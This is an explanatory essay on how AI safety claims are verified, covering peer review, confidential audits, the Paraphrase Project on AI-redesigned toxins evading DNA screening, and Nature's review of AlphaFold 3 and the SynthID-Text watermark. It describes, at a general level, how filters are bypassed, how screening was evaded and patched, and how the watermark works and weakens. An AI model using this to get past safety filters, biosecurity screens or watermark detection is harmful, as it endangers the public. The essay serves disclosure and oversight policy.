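# Confidential review of AI safety technology and the norms of scientific publication

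## How scientists, confidential reviewers and regulators check a claim

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly make safety claims, which are statements that a system, or a safeguard on it, keeps some danger below an acceptable level. A company might claim, for example, that its chatbot will not help a user culture a pathogen, or that a filter catches nearly every attempt to make it do so. Customers, insurers and governments rely on these claims, but the evidence for them often stays inside the company. Scientists, by contrast, expect that anyone competent can check a claim. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, tells its reviewers in *Artifact Review and Badging* that a result is "not fully established unless it can be independently reproduced".

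Suppose a company sells a chatbot with a filter, a smaller program that reads each request and is meant to refuse dangerous ones. Staff write 1,000 dangerous requests, send them, count 990 refusals and announce that the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Artefacts are the things a person would need to rerun this test: the 1,000 requests (called prompts), the code that sent them, the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal, the filter and the chatbot. The result is reproducible if outsiders can obtain it again from what the company has released.

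ACM distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. If the company's own staff rerun the test and the filter again blocks 990 of 1,000 dangerous prompts, the result is repeatable. If a university laboratory gets 990 with the company's prompts and code, it is reproducible. If the laboratory writes its own dangerous prompts, builds its own test and still finds that the filter blocks about 99% of them, the result is replicable. Replication is better evidence of how well the filter works, because reproducing the number mainly shows that the company counted honestly.

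### Three ways of checking

In peer review, the company writes its test up as a paper and sends it to a journal or conference, where a few experts read it in confidence and advise on whether to publish it. ACM treats the whole article as confidential during review, including the fact that it was submitted. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, forbids reviewers to share submitted code or use it for anything except the review (NeurIPS, 2026). It publishes the papers it accepts, together with the reviews and the discussion with the authors, but keeps the reviewers anonymous. It also urges authors to link to their code. Many authors make their work public sooner by posting a preprint, a manuscript that goes online before peer review or without it, and NeurIPS allows this.

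In reviewer-only disclosure, a company shows its evidence to a few named people who have a duty of confidentiality, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and the public gets only a summary or a verdict. The reviewers often work for a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that financial auditors, penetration testers (whom companies hire to break into their own systems) and product-testing laboratories have long worked on similar terms. They want AI companies to adopt the practice in a more orderly form. At present, they write, developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

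Under their proposal, a company might let part of the audit team read its most sensitive files, on company premises and under an especially restrictive agreement. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, with some passages removed.

In a regulatory submission, a company sends a government body its test results or a description of its safeguards, either because a law requires it or because the company has agreed to. The company marks parts of the file as security-sensitive or as trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because rivals lack it. Officials then withhold those parts from the public, including most of the scientists who could have judged them. But officials may be able to ask further questions, penalise false answers and sometimes hold up a product,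 powers that no conference referee has. These powers vary considerably from one law to the next.

Some arrangements combine publication with restricted access. The journal *Science* has published a paper on DNA screening while releasing its most sensitive material only to people who pass stricter checks, an approach called tiered access. Some researchers want conferences to sort safety papers into comparable tiers.

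### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Ten of the 1,000 requests got through the hypothetical filter. Anyone who reads those ten would know how to get past it, so the company has good reason not to publish them. They are an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone do harm. An attacker would also learn which phrasings to avoid from the 990 refused requests, and might learn which topics worry the company most from the scoring rule.

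The other legitimate reason for withholding details is commercial confidentiality. The filter cost money to build, and a rival with its code and training data could copy it cheaply. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, are sceptical of this reason for scientific papers. They argue that if a paper contains enough detail for others to rebuild the method, withholding the code gains the company only a little time over its competitors, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. This argument has more force against a paper that offers a new method than against a safety claim, because the public mostly wants to know whether the filter works, and a company can let outsiders test a filter without revealing its design.

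Suppose the company also ran its test in German, saw the filter refuse only 700 of 1,000 requests, and left that result out. Avoiding embarrassment is not a legitimate reason for secrecy. An opinion column in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, distinguishes protecting technical details from "protecting a company from embarrassment". But the German figure is both embarrassing and hazardous, because an attacker who saw it would know which language to try. The company can therefore cite the hazard to justify a cut it wanted to make anyway, and readers of the redacted page can't tell which reason led to the cut.

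To get round this, the column proposes that evaluators control their own technical conclusions. The company could correct errors, add evidence and point out passages that would create a credible security risk, and an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to hold back. The public version would still record the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the existence of any serious disagreement. In the German case, the public might be told that the filter does markedly worse in some languages, but not which ones. This would still help attackers a little, and somebody has to decide whether the public's need to know outweighs that.

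### What each person can confirm about the filter

A reader who has only the paper can check the arithmetic and judge whether the method, as the company describes it, could support the conclusion. She can also calculate how precise a result from 1,000 trials is. If the prompts were a random sample of all dangerous requests, ten misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.5% to 1.8% (a 95% confidence interval). But staff wrote the prompts, so the interval makes the result look stronger than it is. She needs to know how many harmless requests the filter refuses too, because a filter that refuses everything would catch all 1,000 dangerous prompts.

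A reviewer cannot tell from the reported results alone whether a test took place. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) print two tables of results for a text-classification model and ask which one comes from a real experiment. Both tables are invented, but their numbers are plausible and nothing in them shows that they were made up.

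A confidential reviewer who has the prompts can check more. He may notice that 600 of the 1,000 are rewordings of a single question, or that the scoring rule counts an evasive but half-useful answer as a refusal. If the company also hands over its record of the filter's responses, he can recount the 990. Hicsonmez and colleagues want conference reviewers to routinely do something similar: read an experiment's logs, then rerun the short program that turns raw outputs into a reported score. They tried the second step with five experienced reviewers, who needed about five minutes for a short program and between 45 minutes and an hour for a longer one. This small trial suggests that the check takes little time. They acknowledge that it is limited, because an author who forges results can also forge the outputs and logs. A confidential reviewer who can't run the filter likewise has to trust the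 company's record.

An official with live access to the system doesn't have to rely on the company's record. She can send the company's 1,000 prompts again and count the refusals herself. Then she writes 500 new prompts, and perhaps the filter refuses only 450. She has learnt that the 99% refusal rate applied to the company's own prompts, and that the rate is nearer 90% for requests the engineers had not seen. This is the strongest check of the three, but it covers only the system she tested, on the day she tested it. It doesn't show whether customers get the same version, and companies change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

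The scientist, the confidential reviewer and the regulator all lack a way to show that the filter will stop an attack nobody has thought of yet. The headline figure also doesn't measure what happens when a user keeps trying. With a miss rate of 1%, a user who sends 100 different dangerous requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100) if the attempts are independent, though real attackers learn from each refusal. The three also can't be sure how many tests the company ran before it chose one to report. Keita and Homan want an independent service to sign a tamper-proof record of every experiment, and have built a tool, K-Veritas, to do it. They acknowledge that their scheme misses runs that the author performs entirely outside the tool.

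Deliberate deception is even harder to rule out. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. No test can settle whether it is acceptable to let through one dangerous request in a hundred, because that depends on what the request could lead to and on who gets to decide.

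### Why peer review alone is a weak check

A safety claim needs more than a good journal, because conference referees seldom check results in the way the example describes. A confidential reviewer inside a company may well look harder than they do. Under the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers are welcome to read the supplementary material, which is where the code goes, but are "not required" to. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, reviewers of pure theory papers are not expected to verify every line of a proof. Keita and Homan explain that reviewers work to strict deadlines and have no budget for rerunning experiments, so they can judge whether results are plausible but not whether they are authentic.

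Hicsonmez and colleagues describe how reviewers treated submitted code at recent computer-vision conferences where they served as area chairs, who oversee the reviewers. Of the 74 submissions they handled, 16 came with some code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those submissions mentioned the code, and both said only that the reviewer appreciated the effort. They acknowledge that this is the experience of three people in one subfield. They also counted papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found public code for roughly 40–50% of them, with a fall in 2025.

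Several conferences check code separately through artefact evaluation, which is usually optional and usually happens after a paper is accepted. Keita and Homan add that this check establishes whether the code can produce results, not whether it produced the numbers in the paper. They cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers published over a decade at the top computer-security conferences. Only 40% of the papers had artefacts, and 44% of those artefacts ran. Introducing artefact evaluation committees brought no statistically significant improvement.

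Peer review misses errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 model to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how a reader understands the results. Human experts reviewed 316 of the checker's findings and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate trial, the checker caught only 60% of the errors that the team had planted.

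Much of the checking happens after publication, when anyone can take part. Researchers post doubts about papers on the website PubPeer, and Retraction Watch tracks papers that journals withdraw. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists several top papers that reputable researchers publicly contested, including a privacy paper that won an award in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. According to *MLRC 2026*, published by NeurIPS, reproducing other people's work became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

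AI agents have made this kind of checking far easier. In the summer of 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited volunteers to use coding agents to check the papers ICML had just accepted. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* notes that many AI papers come without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266, about 12%, and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive, often because artefacts were missing.

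A failed rerun does not prove that a claim is false. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how an AI agent checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers that the STAI-X 2026 conference had accepted but not yet published. The agent worked in private, using the authors' code and a form in which they stated what that code could and could not reproduce. Of the 133 checks, 48 succeeded and 85 failed. In 68 of the failures, the agent saw no need to ask the authors for anything. An author may already have declared, for instance, that the data were private or that the full experiment would take too long to run. Three of the successful checks still turned up something that needed explaining or repairing. After human reviewers had gone through the agent's complaints, 20 complaints about ten papers went to their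 authors. The exchange settled all 20, although some results were still not fully verified. Without the authors' explanations, an outsider could have mistaken many of the 85 failures for refutations.

The checkers can be wrong too. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers of the ICML effort withdrew one finding against a paper after noticing that the rerun had compared running times in different units. They could trace the mistake because each team had kept a logbook that others could audit. If a reviewer under a non-disclosure agreement makes the same mistake with the filter's 1,000 prompts, only the company and the reviewer could notice it.

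## The Paraphrase Project: a flaw in DNA screening kept confidential, then published in Science

The *Science* paper on DNA screening, published in October 2025, gives outside scientists a way to request the evidence its authors withheld. It came out of the Paraphrase Project, a Microsoft-led effort to find and fix a flaw in the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order determines the shape it folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A biologist who wants to make a protein usually starts by ordering the DNA that encodes it from a company such as Twist Bioscience. Somebody could order the gene for a toxin in the same way, so many suppliers check who the customer is and use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an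 industry group with more than 40 members in 10 countries, develops shared practices for these checks.

The software mostly looks for similar sequences. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks little like the original but may still fold into a similar shape. This is like paraphrasing a sentence, hence the project's name.

### The first test, in 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, needed a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. As he recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast, he asked Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his staff, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its structure but got past the suppliers' screening software. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer. Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ran these versions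 through their software, which let them pass.

*Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives the number of suppliers in this first test as four. The reporter may have confused this test with the larger study that followed, which covered four screening tools. The article also describes a test by Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software. He ran 10,000 AI-altered versions of a toxin through his own program, which caught almost none of them.

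Horvitz took a write-up to the workshop. *The Paraphrase Project* lists it as an internal Microsoft report dated 27 October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz took the advice and shared the paper quietly with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A biosecurity lead at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In software, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about, so they have no days to prepare before someone can exploit it.

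### Patching before publishing

The team also borrowed its next step from software security. Engineers who find a serious flaw in a program commonly tell the people who can repair it and publish only after it is fixed. AI developers now handle the software flaws that their models find in a similar way. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security executives and set up a small response group modeled on a computer emergency response team, which coordinates the repair of software flaws.

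According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Beal reasoned that the group could tell anyone with the skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such people were already so close to the problem that there was no point in excluding them. Beal saw no reason to tell anyone else.

Wittmann said on the podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But that patch dealt with ricin, and the team needed to know whether the same approach would catch redesigned versions of other dangerous proteins. The confidential work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Around July 2024, the group told DNA suppliers worldwide about the flaw through the industry consortium and directed them to the updated software.

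It helped that few organisations make DNA screening software, so a small group could reach most of them, and that the makers all had much the same problem. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, explains that flaws in these tools, unlike typical software flaws, tend to affect several products at once. A researcher who published a flaw in one company's tool would probably expose its competitors too, so rivals have to share the secret and work on the fix together.

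A patch can't help a supplier that doesn't screen, and some don't, according to the trade journalist Ticong (2025) in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Someone who buys from one of these suppliers doesn't need AI to disguise the order. An *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* acknowledges that many of the largest suppliers screen voluntarily, but its signatories want the United States to require it.

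### What the study measured

For the larger study the team chose 72 proteins, including 62 toxins that are subject to export controls or raise similar concerns and ten viral proteins. They used open-source AI tools to generate roughly 76,000 redesigned versions (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*). Other software then predicted how each version would fold, and the team scored each one on how closely the predicted shape matched the original and on the software's confidence in its prediction. Designs that scored well on both were more likely to work as the original does. Finally, the team ran the designs through four screening tools, before and after the tools' makers patched them.

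The unpatched tools recognised nearly all the natural proteins but differed widely on the redesigned ones. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, quotes a news report that two of the tools did fairly well, one had mixed results and one missed most of the designs. Ticong reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. Three of the four makers then updated their software.

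The team's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives a mean detection rate of 97% after patching, while Ticong gives 72%. The figures probably differ because they cover different sets of designs. The 97% covers only the designs that computer scoring rated most likely to work, while the 72% apparently covers every design, including many that would probably never fold into a working toxin. Screening software has less reason to flag those.

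Screening that detects 97% of the designs most likely to work still misses about 3%. If each design had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who ordered ten would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26). But the supplier would probably flag most of the others and start asking questions about the customer.

The makers also improved their tools in response to results on these same designs, so the tools might do worse on new ones, as the hypothetical chatbot filter did. Wittmann knew of this risk, and the team expanded from one protein to 72 to avoid a patch that worked only on ricin. But new designs from people not involved in the patching would be a harder test.

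### What nobody has tested in a laboratory

The team showed directly that the software missed the designs, but it made none of the proteins, so it had only computer predictions that some of them would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures* that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against developing biological weapons might rule it out.

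A protein design that works on paper may still be hard to produce. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist and synthetic biologist at Newcastle University, pointed out that the study had not considered whether anyone could make the proteins in useful quantities. He noted that the team acknowledged this, and he still thought the risk was serious.

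There are two partial ways around the problem. At a 2025 workshop, Héctor García Martin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested running risky experiments in government facilities under strict controls (proceedings in National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). The other way is to redesign harmless proteins and test whether they still work. In a follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), the original team, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, discusses a laboratory study of this kind. They take it as evidence that the AI tools in that study may not be good enough to make a protein that still works and also differs enough from the original to get past the patched software. This is reassuring about the patch, and it also suggests that far fewer of the 76,000 designs may be dangerous than the headlines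 implied.

### Why Science's referees objected

Before publishing anything, the team asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts what it was safe to say. Some urged full openness so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, and some urged restraint.

James Diggans, a co-author of the study, runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the industry consortium. He told the National Academies workshop that each expert's opinion tended to follow their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious experts had an outsized influence, because he and his co-authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they were good weapons. Diggans concluded that the field needs formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information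 hazard. The preprint that resulted from this process appeared in December 2024.

According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the team had described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it. Horvitz told the newspaper that this didn't surprise him, because the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from replicating the work. In his milder account on the podcast, the manuscript left out some sensitive details and explained why, and the referees asked for some of them.

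These referees noticed that the material needed to check the study was missing and insisted on it, which the conference reviewers in the previous section mostly did not do. Showing the referees the missing details in confidence would not have fully solved the problem, since readers still could not have reproduced the study. Horvitz did not say on the podcast whether the referees ever received the restricted sequences and code.

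The authors then reconsidered each item. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, said that they tried to spell out what harm someone could do with it. They then asked how much easier publication would make that harm for a person who could already set up the open-source tools alone. If publication made little difference, they could release the item. As a result, the *Science* paper contains much that the preprint had left out. The original report on ricin, which McKelvey had advised against distributing, became part of the paper's appendix.

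Wittmann estimated that the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Some of that delay came from having no procedure to follow, and he hopes other teams can now copy the one the team developed.

### How the access scheme works

The authors sorted what remained into tiers by hazard. Alexanian described three kinds of material. The first was the redesigned protein sequences, which would save an attacker some work. The second was the same sequences with a record of whether the screening software had flagged each one. This is more dangerous because it shows which designs got through. The third was the complete code, which would spare an attacker from having to assemble the tools.

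Researchers who want any of this apply to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use, and an expert biosecurity committee reviews the request. Alexanian said the team modelled the checks on how DNA suppliers vet their customers, and designed them to rule people out rather than make everyone prove a special claim to access. Applicants need a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

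IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and if IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Horvitz took the idea from a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University.

Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. Researchers had withheld data before. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* discusses an earlier case in which a major journal allowed authors to leave out normally essential information about a newly discovered, highly lethal toxin. A team that used AI to generate possible nerve agents also withheld the chemical structures. The Paraphrase Project added a standing procedure for outsiders to request the withheld material.

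That is the main difference from reviewer-only disclosure. The authors do not pick who may apply, and they have described the grounds for refusal in advance. But the non-disclosure terms could limit what a successful applicant can publish. If she found that a patched tool regularly missed one group of designs, she could presumably report the problem, but the evidence other scientists would need to check her finding would be restricted.

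### Who has checked the work

The IBBIS committee decides who is a legitimate researcher, but IBBIS employs Alexanian, one of the study's twelve authors, and Microsoft, which led the study, pays for the scheme. Several other authors work for companies that make or use screening software, among them RTX BBN, Battelle, Aclid, Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist. The makers were included because only they could patch their tools. As a result, a scientist who suspects the detection rates are too high has to ask a co-author's employer for the data, and IBBIS also handles the appeal if it refuses her request.

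Participants in the National Academies workshop anticipated this difficulty and listed two practical obstacles to selective access: deciding who defines a legitimate user, and finding someone to maintain the system. Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors whom Horvitz thanked for accepting the scheme, raised fairness at the workshop and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules. A test that relies partly on a recognisable institution is easier to pass for a researcher at a well-known university than for one at a small laboratory abroad.

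No outside replication through IBBIS is publicly known. Regular public counts of applications, approvals and refusals would make the scheme easier to judge. Alexanian did ask people to tell the team why if they try to get access and fail.

An approved applicant could use the sequences and the record of flags to recount the detection rates and check whether the scoring had put the right designs in the "likeliest to work" group. With the code, she could generate new designs. To confirm that a tool flags what the record shows, she would also need the screening software, which is not among the materials Alexanian listed, so she would have to go to the makers. A skilled team could also build its own designs with open tools, without going through IBBIS, and ask the makers to screen them. This would be a stronger test than rerunning the original data.

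Wittmann and colleagues tested the patches further in a follow-up of July 2026. The follow-up was not independent, because all twelve original authors signed it, along with one newcomer, Brittany Rife Magalis of the University of Louisville. They wanted to know whether the patched tools would still recognise a dangerous sequence if a customer ordered it in short pieces. They divided 5,505 sequences from the earlier study into about 700,000 fragments of various lengths and ran these through the four tools. They also ran about 170,000 fragments from harmless proteins to see how often the tools raised false alarms.

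Two of the four tools worked well unchanged. A third missed many dangerous fragments, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better. The team concludes that patched tools are effective against widely used AI design tools. However, the test used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already detected when whole. This is a sensible way to test whether cutting up a sequence hides it, but it leaves out most of the designs that had been hardest to detect. The published charts also identify the makers only by number, so a DNA supplier choosing software cannot tell from them which product was weakest.

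A 2024 US government framework aimed to steer federal research money towards DNA suppliers that screen their orders, and Diggans said in October 2025 that officials were rewriting it. Wittmann and colleagues use the framework as their benchmark and report that two of the tools exceed its requirements. Officials who rely on that result are relying on a team that includes the software makers. IBBIS again holds the detailed data, so a second journal has now accepted this arrangement.

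The practice of patching flaws before publishing them has spread a little further. Alexanian and colleagues report that a consortium of biosecurity groups now has data-sharing agreements for disclosing flaws in screening tools, and has responded to another potential flaw, which a study led by Ben-Gurion University examined. The consortium is setting up a standing working group so that teams that find flaws will know whom to contact. In January 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, by the policy consultant Carter, proposed managed access for the tools themselves, whereas the Paraphrase scheme covers only one study's data and code.

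### Arguments for more openness and for less

Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued at the workshop that scientists should share their work by default and restrict access only for very specific reasons. He thought that controlled access had limits, and that researchers should consider the risks much earlier. If the likely harm is great enough, perhaps nobody should do the research. He also said that many people who build biological AI tools don't care about journals and post their models online. Journals can make tiered access a condition of publication only for developers who submit papers.

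Cost is another objection. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, favours tiered access but warned the workshop that independent academics and small start-ups cannot afford to run such schemes. She wants governments to pay. Few university laboratories could endow a nonprofit, as Microsoft did for its own paper.

Those who want more restriction point out that publication is effectively irreversible. IBBIS can still release a withheld file in five years, but nobody can recall one that is already online. Alexanian said that some of the people the team consulted thought the possible consequences so catastrophic that scientists should never share this kind of information. Others told her that nobody could build defences without it. The project's history supports the second group, because the makers of the screening software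 could not have patched it without seeing the designs. It gives less support to publishing the designs for everyone, since the patch was ready long before the paper.

The value of secrecy depends on how many people would misuse the information. Diggans told reporters that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people actually trying to cause harm this way might be close to zero. If so, the main benefit of withholding the data is to reduce the small chance of a very large disaster. Drew Endy of Stanford University worried that attention to software flaws would distract from a greater threat, secret weapons programmes run by states. A government with its own laboratories could probably make its own DNA, so neither a patch nor an access committee would stop it.

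Schneier doubts that the defence can last, because he expects AI to get better at creating something deadly faster than at detecting the components. Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that current screening software will stop working if design tools learn to make working proteins that barely resemble the natural ones. The alternative is software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, and none is ready for use. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months. The design tools it used were already two years old when the *Science* paper appeared.

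## Nature's review of three AI systems: AlphaFold 3, SynthID-Text and DeepSeek-R1

The referees at *Science* insisted on seeing more of the Paraphrase Project's evidence. *Nature*, the other leading general science journal, published three prominent AI papers between May 2024 and September 2025 that varied widely in how much referees and readers could check. Only the paper on SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text, describes a safety technology. The other two show what the journal has accepted when authors released much less, as with the biology tool AlphaFold 3, or much more, as with the language model DeepSeek-R1.

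### AlphaFold 3: a referee without the code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape that a protein and other molecules, such as DNA or a drug, form together. Abramson, Adler and colleagues presented it on 8 May 2024 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, or at its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, which uses the program to look for drugs. Readers could use the program for free through a website for non-commercial purposes. They also got pseudocode, a step-by-step description that a computer cannot run, but not the code itself or the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

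At least one referee, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, asked repeatedly for AlphaFold 3's code during the review and never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and other scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest, which more than 1,000 people signed. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the trade magazine GEN that within an hour of publication, colleagues were emailing one another to say that they could not test or reproduce the claims.

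Anyone with a non-commercial purpose could submit a molecule to the website and compare the prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory, so the complaint that nobody could test the claims went a little too far. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* used an international contest for predicting protein structures to assess the program when it was available only as a website. But people with only the website can't see why a prediction went wrong or check whether the program works as the paper describes, and Google DeepMind can change or close the site.

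*Nature* defended itself in an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024), arguing that publishing peer-reviewed work from companies "promotes the sharing of knowledge" and that its policy lets editors decide whether authors must release all their code. An opinion writer in the magazine Undark replied that he could not see how anyone verifies research without the tools to do so. The editorial's argument might justify withholding the code from readers, who include Isomorphic's competitors, but it is a weaker reason for withholding it from Dunbrack, because referees already work in confidence.

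Google DeepMind soon promised to release the program within six months. In November, Abramson and colleagues announced in their *Addendum* (2024) that the code was available. According to a *Nature* news report quoted by the website Human Progress, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and only on request.

### How SynthID-Text hides a mark in ordinary words

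Dathathri, See and colleagues, who also work at Google, described SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (October 2024). The watermark lets the company check whether a passage probably came from its chatbot, Gemini, which could help a teacher with a suspicious essay or a newspaper with a suspicious letter. The paper's two main claims are that the detector recognises marked text and that the watermark doesn't make the writing worse.

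A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "the soup was", for example, the model might give "hot" 40%, "good" 30% and "cold" 10%. SynthID-Text changes how the software makes this random pick and leaves the model unchanged.

First, the software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a random-looking number called the seed. It uses the seed to give each candidate word a score of 0 or 1. Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores exactly, but to everyone else they look like coin flips. "Hot" may score 1 after one phrase and 0 after another, so there is no fixed list of favoured words for a reader to notice.

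The software then holds a knockout tournament. It might draw eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so "hot" probably appears several times, and split them into four pairs. In each pair the word with the higher score wins, and a coin flip settles a tie. The four winners meet in a second round with new scores, and the last two meet in a third. The winner becomes the next word.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take about a billion (2^30) candidates for every word, but the software can calculate each word's chance of winning instead of drawing them all. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round. A word that enters with probability p and score g leaves with probability p × (1 + g − r), where r is the combined probability of all the words that scored 1. Both g and r average one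 half over all possible keys, so the bracket averages 1 and the tournament, on average, leaves each word as likely as the model made it. To prevent the text from falling into loops, the software picks the next word without the watermark if the same four tokens come up again in a response.

To detect the watermark, Google scores every word of a passage with the key and averages the scores. It doesn't need the language model for this.

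### A worked example with one round

Suppose there is only one round and the two candidates are always different words, each equally likely to score 0 or 1. The winner scores 0 only if both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time. Marked text therefore averages 0.75 per word, and text written without the key averages 0.5.

The average score of unmarked text also varies by chance. The standard deviation, the usual measure of this spread, is 0.5 for a single word and 0.05 for the average of 100 words (0.5 divided by the square root of 100). The expected score of marked text, 0.75, is five standard deviations above 0.5, and fewer than one unmarked passage in a million would reach it by chance. If Google set the threshold at 0.62, it would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages and still catch nearly all the marked ones. Short passages are much harder to judge, because with only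 20 words the standard deviation is 0.11, which puts 0.75 just over two standard deviations above 0.5.

Predictable text is harder still to watermark, because the tournament can only choose between words that the model might have written anyway. Suppose the model gives one word a 95% probability and an alternative the other 5%. Both candidates will be the same word about 90% of the time, and in those cases the tournament has no effect. The winner's average score therefore falls from 0.75 to about 0.524, which over 100 words is only about half a standard deviation above chance. It would take about 11,000 such words to make the watermark as clear as it is in 100 words of the ideal case.

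Extra rounds help because each adds another score per word, but the returns diminish as the choice of words narrows. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger models also tend to be more certain of the next word. The mark may therefore weaken as models improve, even if nobody tries to remove it.

### What outsiders can check without the key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. SynthID-Text follows this principle. Google published the method and, according to its developer page, released working code. If Google also released the key, a forger could put Gemini's watermark on text that Gemini never wrote, and a cheat could edit an essay until its watermark score dropped.

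Hiding the key harms science less than hiding the dangerous prompts in the chatbot-filter example, because the key is not evidence for the claim. Any other random key should work as well. A researcher can generate her own key, mark text from a freely available model, mix it with human writing and count how often the detector is right. Google's detection tests used two sizes of its Gemma model and one model from the French company Mistral, all of which outsiders can download. The models answered questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, and human answers served as the unmarked text.

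To test whether the watermark affected quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini users' requests to a version with the watermark and an equal number to one without, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked version, but neither was statistically significant. A referee could have asked to see the records but could not have repeated the experiment, because only Google can run tests on Gemini's users.

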